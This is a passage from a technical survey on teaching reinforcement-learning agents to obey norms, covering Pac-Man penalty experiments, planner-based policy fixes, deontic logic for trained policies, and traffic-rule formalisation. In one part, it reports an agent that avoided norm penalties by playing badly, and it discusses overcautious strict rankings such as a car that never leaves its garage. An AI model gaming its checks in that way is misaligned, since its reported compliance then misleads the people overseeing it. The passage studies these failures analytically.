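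Penalties still have an advantage over direct ranking because they work with any agent that maximises reward, whereas ranking requires a special learning algorithm. In *Safety embedding*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) are trying to combine the two. They use lexicographic learning with neural networks to design an environment in which safety always comes before the task, and aim to avoid the heavy computation that earlier embedding methods require. They describe this as work in progress.

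### What a ranking costs the task

A norm can also conflict with the task a user has assigned. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) measures the effect on the task in 1,000 random search-and-rescue scenarios. Its agents are planners with handwritten rules for changing their plans along the way. They don't learn, so the results show how a given priority affects the task without any influence from training.

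The agent drives a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones, which a norm forbids it to enter. The user assigns it one victim, whom it must reach within 45 time units. Some versions of the agent may also stop to help other victims nearby. When driving through a hazard took no extra time, the agents completed the assigned rescue at these rates:

| Agent | Avoids hazards | Stops to help others | Assigned victim rescued |
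|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Only if it can still reach the assigned victim | 81.1% |

The three agents that avoid hazards never entered one. Obeying the norm lowered the deontic agent's task success rate by 19 percentage points. In a second version of the game, each move into a hazard cell took five extra time units. The amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%, while the deontic agent's was 81.3%, so the obedient agent also did better at the task. A test in which breaking the norm is itself slow or risky can therefore make obedience appear to have no downside.

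The order of the remaining priorities also matters. Without the extra time penalty, the dutiful agent rescued an average of 1.54 victims per scenario, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, which often abandoned the assigned victim for someone closer. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping a commitment is a separate requirement from obeying prohibitions and helping others.

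The ban itself may account for only part of the 19-point loss. When its next move would take it into a hazard, the deontic agent replaces only that move and keeps the rest of its plan. A planner that looked for a hazard-free route from the start might reach more victims in time.

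## Pac-Man with deep neural networks

Calculating the penalties exactly was already demanding in the merchant game and would not be feasible for a full game of Pac-Man. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld and colleagues therefore keep the normative restraining bolt but replace the table of Q-values with a neural network and the exact calculation with a search.

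The maze measures 5 by 18 cells and holds 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. Scoring is the same as in the normative supervisor's tests. Pac-Man can eat up to four ghosts per game, and the maximum score is 1,795, or 995 if he eats no ghosts.

### Automaton states as network inputs

Neufeld and colleagues use two learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of each action in a given state and learns from random samples of the agent's recent moves. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a network to output the probability of choosing each action and limits how much one update can change those probabilities.

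The network also needs the current state of each norm's automaton as input. It receives one number per automaton state, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. For the shop automaton, "clear" would be (1, 0) and "owing" would be (0, 1). The other inputs are 83 features of the game, such as the location of the nearest food, the locations of the ghosts and the score.

Ten automata with two states each would make a table of Q-values 1,024 times larger, but a neural network needs only 20 more inputs. However, the theorems about optimal policies no longer apply, because the network only approximates an optimal policy and may behave badly in combinations of automaton states that were rare in training.

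For a simple ban on eating ghosts, the extra inputs never change, because the automaton returns to its initial state after each violation. They matter for a duty with a deadline, because they indicate whether Pac-Man still has to fulfil it.

In another version, the network takes the screen image as input instead of the 83 features. A program converts each image to greyscale, shrinks it to a third of its height and width, and stacks two consecutive frames so that the network can detect movement. Three convolutional layers then pick out local patterns in the images. The network combines their output with the automaton states just before its last few layers.

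### A car that never leaves the garage

The ordered bolt ranks norms strictly and always puts the agent's own task last. Neufeld and colleagues object to this with the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some risk of a collision, a strict ranking keeps the car in the garage, however small the risk and whatever its user wants. The lexicographic Pac-Man in Neufeld's earlier tests stayed at its starting position for the same reason. The agent will also break less important norms any number of times to make a violation of the top norm even slightly less likely.

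Neufeld and colleagues instead let the designer define a score for finished policies and look for a policy that scores well. Their own score is

$$\zeta = \frac{\text{mean game score}}{\text{highest possible game score}} + \sum_i b^{\,w(i)} \left(1 - \frac{\text{mean violations of norm } i}{\text{most possible violations}}\right)$$

The number $w(i)$ is the norm's rank. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. The base $b$ is at least 1 and sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. A 1983 result of Sherali and Soyster implies that a large enough $b$ reproduces the strict ranking, but Neufeld and colleagues choose a smaller value.

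For example, suppose driving earns 90% of the possible reward and causes an average of 0.001 collisions per trip, where the maximum is one. With a single norm of rank 1, driving scores $0.9 + 0.999b$ and staying parked in the garage scores $b$, so driving is better whenever $b$ is below 900.

So the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable and set $b$ accordingly. The score also divides each norm's violations by the maximum possible number, so if Pac-Man can break one norm four times per game and another of the same rank only once, each violation of the first counts a quarter as much.

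### Six sets of norms

Neufeld and colleagues combine four norms into six norm bases:

- **Vegan.** Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- **Vegetarian.** The same ban applies, but a strong permission allows Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost.
- **Hungry.** Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- **Hungry vegan.** Both the ban and the duty to eat a ghost apply, and the duty has priority.
- **Hungry vegetarian.** This adds the permission to eat the blue ghost.
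- **Hungry penalty vegan.** This adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to the hungry vegan norms: after eating a ghost, Pac-Man must give up a turn by choosing "stop".

The deadline in the hungry norm comes early. Pac-Man gains 10 points for each pellet and loses 1 for each move, so it can reach 100 points with its twelfth pellet. It has to find a power pellet and catch a ghost before then.

The timing of the labels also matters. Under the formula for achievement obligations, Pac-Man must eat the ghost at least one step before the deadline. But eating a ghost earns 200 points, which takes the score past the 100-point deadline in the same move. The deadline label therefore has to lag behind the score, or eating a ghost would never satisfy the obligation.

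### Searching for penalties

The agent never sees the score $\zeta$. It learns from the game's points and the bolt's penalties, as before, and the score only helps the designer choose the penalties. For each norm base, a search program ran 100 trials:

1. The program picks a penalty between 50 and 5,000 for each norm, favouring values similar to those that scored well in earlier trials.
2. It trains five policies with these penalties.
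3. It tests each policy on 1,000 games and computes $\zeta$ from the averages, with $b = 10$.

This needs no model of the game, but it takes a lot of computation. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one processor core, so 100 trials of five such policies would take one core about 2,500 hours, or more than three months. But the trials can run in parallel, and the vegan rule needed only 2.5 million steps per policy.

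For the vegan rule, raising the penalty reduced both violations and the game score until both levelled off. The search settled on a penalty of 1,637, about eight times what a ghost is worth. The exact calculation is designed to find the smallest penalty that works, but nothing in the search favours small penalties. Neufeld and colleagues also tried the search on the merchant game, where it found different penalties from the exact method but led to the same policy.

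When norms conflict, a penalty can be too high. In the hungry vegan trials, an excessive penalty for eating ghosts made Pac-Man miss the deadline more often.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the effect of $b$ on the hungry vegetarian norms. Pac-Man can miss the deadline once per game and eat the orange ghost twice, so missing the deadline counts as much as eating 20 orange ghosts when $b = 10$, and as much as eating four when $b = 2$. As $b$ rose, the best penalties made Pac-Man meet the deadline only slightly more often, while it ate many more orange ghosts. Its game score also rose, since those ghosts are worth points. Pac-Man probably met the deadline more often because any ghost satisfies the hungry norm, and eating the orange one carried a relatively smaller penalty.

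This supports the case against strict ranking, because the agent committed many minor violations for very little gain in compliance with the major norm. But Neufeld and colleagues searched for penalties only with $b = 10$, then rescored those trials for the other values of $b$. The search had concentrated on penalties that suit $b = 10$, so better ones may exist for the other values.

### Where the lost points went

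After the search, Neufeld and colleagues trained 20 new policies for each setting and tested each on 10,000 games. They ran both DQN and PPO with the chosen penalties, although the search had used only one of the two algorithms for each norm base.

The last column of the table subtracts 200 points for every ghost eaten, to show how well Pac-Man played the rest of the game. All ghosts count as forbidden under the vegan norms, but only orange ones do under the vegetarian norms.

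| Norm base | Algorithm | Games with missed deadline | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Mean score | Score without ghost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.712 | 84.2% | 1490 | 748 |
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.644 | 85.2% | 1498 | 770 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 | 867 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 | 838 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1214 | 822 |
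| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 | 812 |
| Hungry | DQN | 12.1% | – | 82.4% | 1438 | – |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83.2% | 1441 | – |
| Hungry vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 | 26 |
| Hungry vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 | 702 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN | 17.3% | 0.206 | 89.4% | 1223 | 809 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 4.8% | 0.400 | 86.4% | 1194 | 756 |
| Hungry penalty vegan | DQN | 11.9% | 0.860 | 77.4% | 856 | 684 |
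| Hungry penalty vegan | PPO | 3.3% | 1.099 | 90.0% | 1030 | 810 |

Under the vegan rule, the DQN agent ate 0.009 ghosts per game instead of 3.71, and its score fell by 621 points, or 42%. The ghosts it no longer ate were worth 741 points, so it earned about 119 more points from the rest of the game, mostly because it won more often. Winning instead of losing adds 1,000 points to the score, so the nine-percentage-point rise in its win rate accounts for about 89 of the 119. The PPO agent lost 728 points from ghosts and gained 68 elsewhere.

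These agents therefore lost only the reward for the forbidden act itself when they obeyed the norm, as did the agents trained with norm-guided learning in the small maze. An agent that doesn't hunt ghosts presumably runs into fewer dangerous ones. Agents could lose more in a task where the norm forbids the best way to reach the goal.

Whether DQN or PPO did better under the vegan rule depends on $b$. PPO ate fewer ghosts, so a strict ranking places it first. With $b = 10$, each ghost eaten lowers $\zeta$ as much as losing about 4,490 game points. PPO's advantage of 0.004 ghosts per game is then worth only 18 points, and DQN scored 30 points more, so DQN ranks higher. PPO ranks higher once $b$ is above about 16.

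Under the vegetarian norms, the PPO agent complied better than the DQN agent but ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.82 without norms. It gave up about 217 points that the norms allowed it to earn, and a count of violations doesn't capture this overcaution. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO has more trouble using these features to tell the ghosts apart.

### Eating exactly one ghost

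Under the hungry vegan norms, Pac-Man should eat one ghost early and then no more. The PPO agent missed the deadline in 3.6% of games and ate more than one ghost in 5.6%. Its average of 1.03 vegan violations per game is nearly ideal, since the more important norm requires one violation.

The DQN agent won only 18% of its games. It ate a ghost in at most 9.3% of games and missed the deadline in 40.6%. In the remaining games, at least half of the total, it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points. It avoided both penalties in these games by playing badly, since an agent that never reaches 100 points can't miss the deadline. The averages don't show whether the network learned to do this or just failed to learn the game, but either way the violation counts make its behaviour look much better than it was.

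This is not quite a fair test of DQN, because the search had chosen the penalties using PPO. But DQN was also much worse than PPO at following these norms in preliminary tests with hand-picked penalties.

Adding permission to eat the blue ghost largely removes the conflict, since Pac-Man can meet the deadline without eating a forbidden ghost. DQN then won 89% of its games, missed the deadline in 17.3% of all games, and ate 0.21 orange ghosts per game. With an alternative set of penalties, the same algorithm missed the deadline in 7.8% of games and ate 0.05 orange ghosts per game, but scored 41 fewer points. The alternative penalties also have a higher $\zeta$ at $b = 10$, so 100 trials don't reliably find the best penalties.

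In the contrary-to-duty case, the DQN agent always gave up its turn after eating a ghost. The PPO agent failed to do so 0.0032 times per game, or about once for every 340 ghosts it ate. Without norms, the agents had failed to stop after more than 90% of the ghosts they ate. Compliance was strong, but the duty was easy, since Pac-Man usually loses only one point by stopping for a turn. The merchant had to give up much more to obey its duty to hand over its goods.

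Adding this duty also raised DQN's win rate from 18% to 77%, even though an extra obligation shouldn't make the game easier. The search chose new penalties for the new norm base, and these may have suited DQN better. If so, DQN did poorly without the extra duty more because of the penalties chosen than because the conflict was difficult.

### Learning from the screen

Neufeld and colleagues tested only DQN on images. With the vegan rule, DQN ate 0.0009 ghosts per game and won 88% of games, compared with 3.65 ghosts and 84% without norms. With the vegetarian norms, it ate 0.10 orange ghosts per game, about twice as many as when it used the 83 features. Scared ghosts turn very pale shades of orange and blue, which makes them hard to tell apart in the image.

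Results under the hungry norm varied between agents. On average, the agents missed the deadline in 14% of games and won 65%, but the best ones missed it in 7% and won 86%.

Training failed for all three norm bases that combine the hungry norm with a ban. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a mistake and its penalty. Pac-Man receives the penalty for not eating a ghost only when it reaches 100 points, many moves after it could have caught one, while the penalty for eating a ghost is immediate. The network therefore easily learns to avoid ghosts but has trouble learning that it should have eaten one. They suggest addressing this with reward shaping like that used with reward machines, but expect it to need significant changes to work with norms.

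Even in the successful tests, the labels came from the game itself, so the automata always received correct information and the network didn't have to recognise violations on the screen.

### Correcting a policy with a planner

A rival method adds norms to an already trained policy. Adam and Eiter (2025) call the result a policy fix in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*. They use answer-set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes rules describing what counts as a solution and a solver finds the solutions.

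Their definition starts from the worst case. Let $p(s,t)$ be the penalty for violating the norm in state $s$ at time $t$. A policy fix at time $t$ is a policy

$$\pi' = \arg\min_{\pi''} \max_{\sigma} \sum_{t'>t} p(s_{t'},t')$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over every course of events that could follow from $\pi''$. If several policies tie, the fix is the one that stays closest to the agent's own ranking of actions. The agent therefore keeps as much of its learned behaviour as the norm allows.

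Planning for the whole future is far too slow, so the solver plans only the next $k$ moves. In Pac-Man it works like this:

1. The program generates possible sequences of $k$ moves.
2. It checks each sequence against every way the ghosts could move during that time.
3. It rejects a sequence if any of these ghost movements would lead to a violation. If every sequence fails, it chooses one with the lowest penalty.
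4. Among the remaining sequences, it prefers the one that best fits the agent's learned ranking.
5. Pac-Man makes the first move, and the program plans again.

With $k = 1$, this amounts to the normative supervisor, as Adam and Eiter point out. A larger $k$ extends the supervisor's short horizon.

The benefit is clearest in Gardener, a grid game in which the agent kills any plant or frog it steps on. The agent first learns to reach a target quickly, and the designer then adds a norm against killing. On 100-by-100 grids with plants but no frogs, the unmodified agent killed 11.2 plants on average. Planning one move ahead reduced this to 6.0, and planning six moves ahead, with a view of five cells in each direction, reduced it to 2.7.

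Frogs make planning much slower because they move at random. With the same view, planning four moves ahead took an average of 1.4 seconds per move, while planning six ahead took 6.5 seconds. The number of deaths was almost the same.

Adam and Eiter also encountered a version of the garage problem. A strict fix prevents every violation but may keep the agent from ever reaching a target that has a frog near it. They therefore used a variant in their experiments that weighs expected reward against penalties, so their agents sometimes break the norm.

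In a Pac-Man maze with four ghosts, the learned agent ate 2.28 ghosts per game. With a view of five cells, planning one move ahead reduced this to 0.09, and planning six moves ahead reduced it to 0.03. The win rate rose from 81% to 88%. The score fell by 369 points, less than the roughly 450 points that the uneaten ghosts were worth, so here too the agent played the rest of the game better. In a two-ghost maze the same size as the supervisor's, planning further ahead barely changed the number of ghosts eaten, because planning one move ahead was nearly always enough. Planning took at most 54 milliseconds per move on average.

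*OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) brings this kind of planning into the training of deep networks. The agent learns the norms while it trains, so compliance becomes part of the policy.

### Comparing the methods

Neufeld and colleagues compare their agents with both methods under the vegan and vegetarian norms. They took the figures for those methods from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead of running the methods themselves.

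| Method | Norm base | Games won | Mean score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining bolt, DQN | Vegan | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | Vegan | 89% | 839 | 0.005 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegan | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Policy fixes | Vegan | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Restraining bolt, DQN | Vegetarian | 90% | 1214 | 0.053 |
| Restraining bolt, PPO | Vegetarian | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |
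| OFTEN-DEEPRL | Vegetarian | 88% | 1139 | 0.03 |
| Policy fixes | Vegetarian | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |

The restraining bolts did clearly better under the vegan rule. Under the vegetarian norms, no method was best on every measure. DQN had the highest score but also the most violations. PPO had the fewest violations but left many permitted ghosts uneaten. OFTEN-DEEPRL had nearly as few violations and scored 176 points more than PPO.

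The methods also had different amounts of training. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents played many more moves, though planning in the competing methods makes each training step considerably slower. For the vegan rule, the search for penalties also required training 500 policies for 2.5 million steps each, or 1.25 billion steps in total. A fair comparison would give each method the same computing time, including the time spent finding penalties.

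The planners need someone to write an abstract model of the game, including how Pac-Man and the ghosts can move, and if the model is wrong, the planner can approve a harmful move. A restraining bolt needs only the labels and a violation specification for each norm. But a policy fix can enforce a new norm without retraining. Adam and Eiter designed it for this purpose, as an interim measure until a retrained policy is ready, so it is fairer to compare its 0.19 violations per game with the 3.7 of an agent without the norm.

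Finally, the comparison covers only the two simplest norm bases. Policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL handle norms that the agent must obey at every step, but not duties to achieve something before a deadline, so nobody has compared the methods on the hungry norms. Answer-set programming itself doesn't impose this limit. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP* (2023), represent norms as weak constraints, which a solution may break for a penalty. They develop this encoding using well-known paradoxes of deontic logic and then use it to filter Pac-Man's moves.

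## Checking and changing the obligations of a trained policy

In the methods described so far, somebody writes the norms and gives them to the agent as rules for a theorem prover, penalties or constraints on a planner. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) starts from the agent's reward instead. In its logic, an agent ought to bring something about if all its strategies with the highest expected value do so. One program checks whether an agent has a given obligation, and another changes a policy until it meets an obligation chosen by the designer.

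### What an agent ought to see to

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call their logic Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic, or EAU. It is a stit logic (short for "sees to it that"), which represents time as a tree. The agent chooses an action at each branching point, and each complete branch is a history, one way that events could go. Each action rules out some histories, and the agent sees to it that $p$ if $p$ is true in every history that remains.

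Suppose a delivery drone reaches the edge of a park. It can fly across or go around. If it goes around, it comes to a corner where it can stay on the road or cut across the park after all. With the numbers from an abstract example by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, its strategies have these values:

| Strategy | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 10 or 5, equally likely | **7.5** |
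| Go around and stay on the road | 7 for certain | 7 |
| Go around, then cut across | 8 with probability 0.7, 4 with probability 0.3 | 6.8 |

Crossing at once is best. The drone flies over the park in both of the histories that this action leaves open, so it ought to see to it that it flies over the park. It has no duty to earn 10 points, because it does so in only one of the two histories. But it does have a duty to make the probability of earning 10 points at least 0.5. In general,

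$$\otimes[\alpha\ \textit{cstit}: p]\ \text{ is true} \iff K \subseteq |p|\ \text{ for every optimal action } K$$

where $\alpha$ is the agent, $K$ is the set of histories that an action leaves open, and $|p|$ is the set of histories in which $p$ is true.

Now suppose that staying on the road is worth 8 instead of 7. Going around becomes the best first action, but it doesn't guarantee that the drone avoids the park, because the drone could still cut across at the corner. Under the original version of EAU, from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), the drone therefore has no duty to avoid the park. The 2024 version adds strategic obligations, which depend on what happens if the agent follows an optimal strategy to the end. Under these, raising the value of staying on the road by one point reverses the drone's duty, so that it ought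 to avoid the park.

Few outcomes are guaranteed in an uncertain environment, so $p$ is usually a formula of PCTL, a temporal logic that sets bounds on probabilities. For example, $P_{\ge 0.75}[\Box\neg\textit{playground}]$ means that the agent has at least a 75% chance of never entering the playground. PCTL doesn't discount this probability, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. But a run with ten visits to the playground counts the same as a run with one.

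Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that in EAU an agent never has an obligation it can't fulfil or two obligations that directly conflict, because all its obligations come from the same optimal strategies. A parent who must choose between obeying the speed limit and saving a dying child therefore faces no dilemma, and ought to do whichever has the higher expected value. Anything unavoidable is also obligatory, including starting from the starting state.

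### Checking an obligation

The checking program takes an MDP with labelled states and a PCTL formula, and works in three steps:

1. It computes the optimal policy, for example by value iteration.
2. It fixes the agent's choices according to this policy. The MDP then becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state.
3. It uses a model checker to find out whether the chain satisfies the formula. If so, the agent has the obligation.

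The result is correct for the given MDP unless several policies are optimal. In that case, an obligation should be true only if all of them fulfil it, but the program picks one and checks only that. If crossing the park and staying on the road were both worth 7.5, the drone would not be obligated to do either, but the program would report an obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that the program could check every optimal policy instead.

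In *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024) tested the program on a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions. They checked 20 formulas and published times for seven, each between 21 and 25 seconds on a laptop processor.

They also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. The program puts the agent in a state it could reach only by violating the first obligation, then checks the second obligation from there. In EAU, an agent always has obligations after a breach, because some strategy is always best from its new state. But EAU makes the right response obligatory only if the reward favours it, so a murderer who gets no more reward for killing gently has no duty to do so.

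### When the reward is wrong

The same problem affects primary duties, since a badly chosen reward produces bad obligations. If the park contains a children's playground and the reward ignores it, the drone in the first example still ought to fly over the children.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas reply that EAU isn't committed to any ethical theory, and is called utilitarian only because it evaluates utility. They use it to describe what an agent is trying to achieve, so that the designer can object if the aim is wrong. For example, a self-driving car's reward may permit the car to endanger other people to protect its passengers. Unless somebody discovers this permission, designers can't correct it and other drivers can't take precautions.

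This is a reasonable use of the logic, but it gives "ought" an unusual meaning. A norm usually sets a standard that the agent might prefer to ignore. In EAU, an agent that maximises its reward perfectly never violates an obligation, no matter how it affects others.

The designer also has to know which obligations to check. A nurse robot might have the expected duty to help a patient, but also a surprising one to speed away afterwards at least 40% of the time. Even a small model can have more than 100,000 short formulas, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 paper therefore presents a search program that suggests obligations, asks the designer to rate how interesting each one is from 0 to 100, and learns from the ratings what to suggest next.

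Four computer science graduate students tried the program on a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. After 30 ratings, each student rated ten new suggestions from the program and ten random obligations. The suggestions averaged 66 and the random obligations 13. This shows that the program can avoid trivial formulas, but the grid had no ethical content, so the test can't show whether the program would uncover a harmful obligation.

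### Changing a policy to meet an obligation

When a designer finds that the optimal policy does something unacceptable, the second program can change the policy. In the main test, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital through a windy grid. It earns 10 points for each step it spends at the hospital and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The designers want the drone to avoid a playground with a probability of at least 0.75. Meeting this requirement may nearly double the length of its route.

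The optimal policy doesn't meet this requirement, so by the definition above the drone has no such obligation. The designers impose the requirement from outside, as they would with the normative supervisor. But here they state it as a probability, and the program changes the policy directly, without a penalty or a filter.

The program needs the MDP's transition probabilities, the formula, and the optimal policy as a starting point. It treats the probability of choosing each action in each state as an adjustable number. It then calculates two gradients, which show how small changes to these probabilities would affect the expected reward and the chance of satisfying the formula. It does this with a method that Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) presented in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* and applied to models with over a million states.

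Abbas and colleagues compared two ways of using the gradients:

- **Average gradient.** The program follows the average of the two gradients. The drone's chance of avoiding the playground rose to almost 100%, but its expected reward fell from 142 to below 110. This method doesn't guarantee that the policy will reach the required probability.
- **Alternating gradient.** The program improves the chance of compliance until it reaches the threshold, then improves the reward until compliance drops too low, and so on. The chance of compliance settled around 75% and the expected reward rose to almost 120. Abbas and colleagues say that this method brings compliance near the threshold, or as high as possible if the threshold is out of reach.

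"Near" can mean slightly below, so the designer should check the final policy before using it. Each gradient took about 0.3 seconds to calculate, and the policy settled after about 300 gradients, or 90 seconds. Abbas and colleagues suggest that an agent could therefore adapt to new obligations while in use, though they say this needs more testing.

They prefer the alternating method because it earns almost 10% more reward while meeting the obligation. But a drone with a 75% chance of avoiding the playground carries biohazardous material over it on about one flight in four, whereas the drone that followed the average gradient almost never did. An agent that maximises reward subject to a threshold will take as much risk as the threshold allows, so the designer should set it at the highest risk they would accept. In a later paper, Makarova and Abbas point out that engineers often derive such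 thresholds from the failure rates of a system's components.

### Two rewards and a circular definition

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to reconcile imposed obligations with a logic that derives obligations from utility. An explicit reward represents the agent's mission, such as delivering material quickly. A policy maximises a second, implicit deontic reward exactly when it fulfils the obligation. The agent should consider only policies that maximise the deontic reward and pick the one that is best for its mission.

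This answers the objection that the drone's delivery points shouldn't determine its duties. However, nobody has the deontic reward. To write it, a designer would need to know which histories are best and have a logical formula that identifies them. The formula would then determine the utility, although in a stit logic the utility is supposed to determine the obligation. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity and say it seems to make a deontic utility unnecessary. In practice, their program uses only the mission's reward and the formula.

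In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) also derives obligations from expected value, but values outcomes by how desirable they are. He applies this to the Miners' Puzzle, in which ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and a flood is coming. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If both shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, so the rescuer ought to block neither. The values in this example plausibly reflect what matters, but somebody still has to supply them.

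### A stronger guarantee with a gap

Makarova and Abbas also give a new algorithm for changing a policy. It starts from a policy that meets the obligation and then improves it one state at a time:

1. For each action available in the state, the program calculates the probability of satisfying the formula if the agent takes that action and then follows its current policy.
2. It discards the actions for which this probability is below the threshold.
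3. It switches to the remaining action with the highest Q-value if this increases the expected reward.

According to their theorem, the algorithm stops at a policy that meets the obligation and that no permitted change in a single state can improve. The proof relies on the assumption, which isn't always true, that the whole policy still meets the obligation from the start if every new action passes the test in its own state.

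Suppose the drone must have a probability of at least 0.75 of reaching the hospital without entering the playground. Its first move is safe with probability 0.8, and otherwise the wind blows it into the playground. From the next cell, it can take a long route that is always safe or a short one that is safe with probability 0.75. With the long route, its overall chance of success is 0.8. The short route meets the 0.75 requirement when checked from that cell and earns more reward, so the program switches to it, and the overall chance falls to $0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.6$. The program could prevent this by recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each change.

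Even when the theorem holds, the algorithm may settle on a poor policy. Makarova and Abbas tested it on two MDPs, with four and six states. In one test on the larger MDP, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, although the best compliant policy was worth 78.71. Occasional random changes helped it move on from such poor policies, but in a test with a different obligation it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

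The algorithm also considers only policies that always choose the same action in a given state. Suppose a safe route always avoids the playground and is worth 100 points, while a risky one avoids it half the time and is worth 140. A drone that needs a 75% chance of avoiding the playground must always take the safe route. If it could choose between the two at random with equal odds, it would meet the threshold exactly and earn 120 points on average. The gradient method allows such mixtures. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) notes that PCTL requirements can make both randomness and memory necessary, and that finding a suitable policy is undecidable in general if the policy may depend on the whole history.

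### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees apply to a model of the environment. The cart model is a DAC-MDP, a model built from recorded experience. It predicts the result of an action by averaging the results recorded in similar states. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that DAC-MDPs "accurately abstract neural decision policies", but according to *DeepAveragers* (2020), which introduced them, the best policy in a DAC-MDP can be arbitrarily far from optimal in the real environment without further assumptions. The policy's performance depends on how smoothly values change between similar states and how well the data cover the environment.

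The checker also computes its own optimal policy for the model. If a neural network chooses differently in some states, the result may not apply to it. To check the network itself, a designer could replace the optimal choices in the model with the network's choices, but the result would still depend on the model's transition probabilities.

Small errors in these probabilities matter most for a policy that only just meets its threshold. Suppose the drone makes ten moves near the playground, each with a 2.8% risk of being blown in. Its chance of staying out is $0.972^{10}$, or about 75%. If the real risk is 4% per move, this falls to 66%. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for computing policies that still perform well when the MDP's probabilities change, and tests it on a few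 hundred benchmarks. Used with a deontic constraint, such a method would require the drone to meet its threshold for every wind strength the designer considers plausible.

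## Traffic rules for learned driving and ship navigation

The drone's designers could choose both the duty and the threshold, but a car or ship must obey laws written for people, in terms such as "safe distance" and "keep out of the way". A program can enforce these laws only after someone has translated the terms into metres and seconds. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) does this for maritime law, then restricts a learning agent steering a simulated container ship to actions that comply. Road law has more rules and exceptions, so it shows more clearly what the translation involves.

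### Turning legal terms into measurements

German law requires drivers to keep far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turn this and other motorway rules into formulas. They combine the statute with court decisions, legal commentary and lawyers' advice, and write each rule in precise natural language so that lawyers can check it. They then build a formula for it from measurable predicates. They argue that traffic laws are vague partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas an automated car records everything around it.

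Their safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_k^2}{2b_k} - \frac{v_p^2}{2b_p} + v_k t_d$$

where $v_k$ is the car's own speed, $v_p$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, $b_k$ and $b_p$ are the strongest braking each can manage, and $t_d$ is the car's reaction time. The formula takes the car's own braking distance, subtracts that of the vehicle ahead, and adds the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

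Maierhofer and colleagues set $b_k$ to 10 m/s², $b_p$ to 10.5 m/s² and $t_d$ to 0.3 seconds. Because they assume that the vehicle ahead brakes harder, they only need to compare where the two vehicles stop. If the vehicle behind could brake harder, the two might collide while still moving, even though their calculated stopping points are apart.

The first two rows below use these values, and the other two show what happens when the braking or the reaction time is worse:

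| Own speed | Speed of vehicle ahead | Own braking | Reaction time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h | 108 km/h | 10 m/s² | 0.3 s | 11.1 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 km/h | 10 m/s² | 0.3 s | 33.2 m |
| 108 km/h | 108 km/h | 8 m/s² | 0.3 s | 22.4 m |
| 108 km/h | 108 km/h | 10 m/s² | 1 s | 32.1 m |

A car whose brakes are slightly weaker than its designer assumed can therefore obey the formula and still crash.

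The full rule also needs an exception for drivers who did nothing wrong. If another vehicle cuts in, the gap may suddenly be too small, so the rule gives the car three seconds to restore it:

$$\Box\big((\textit{same lane} \wedge \textit{ahead} \wedge \neg\textit{recent cut-in}) \rightarrow \textit{safe distance}\big)$$

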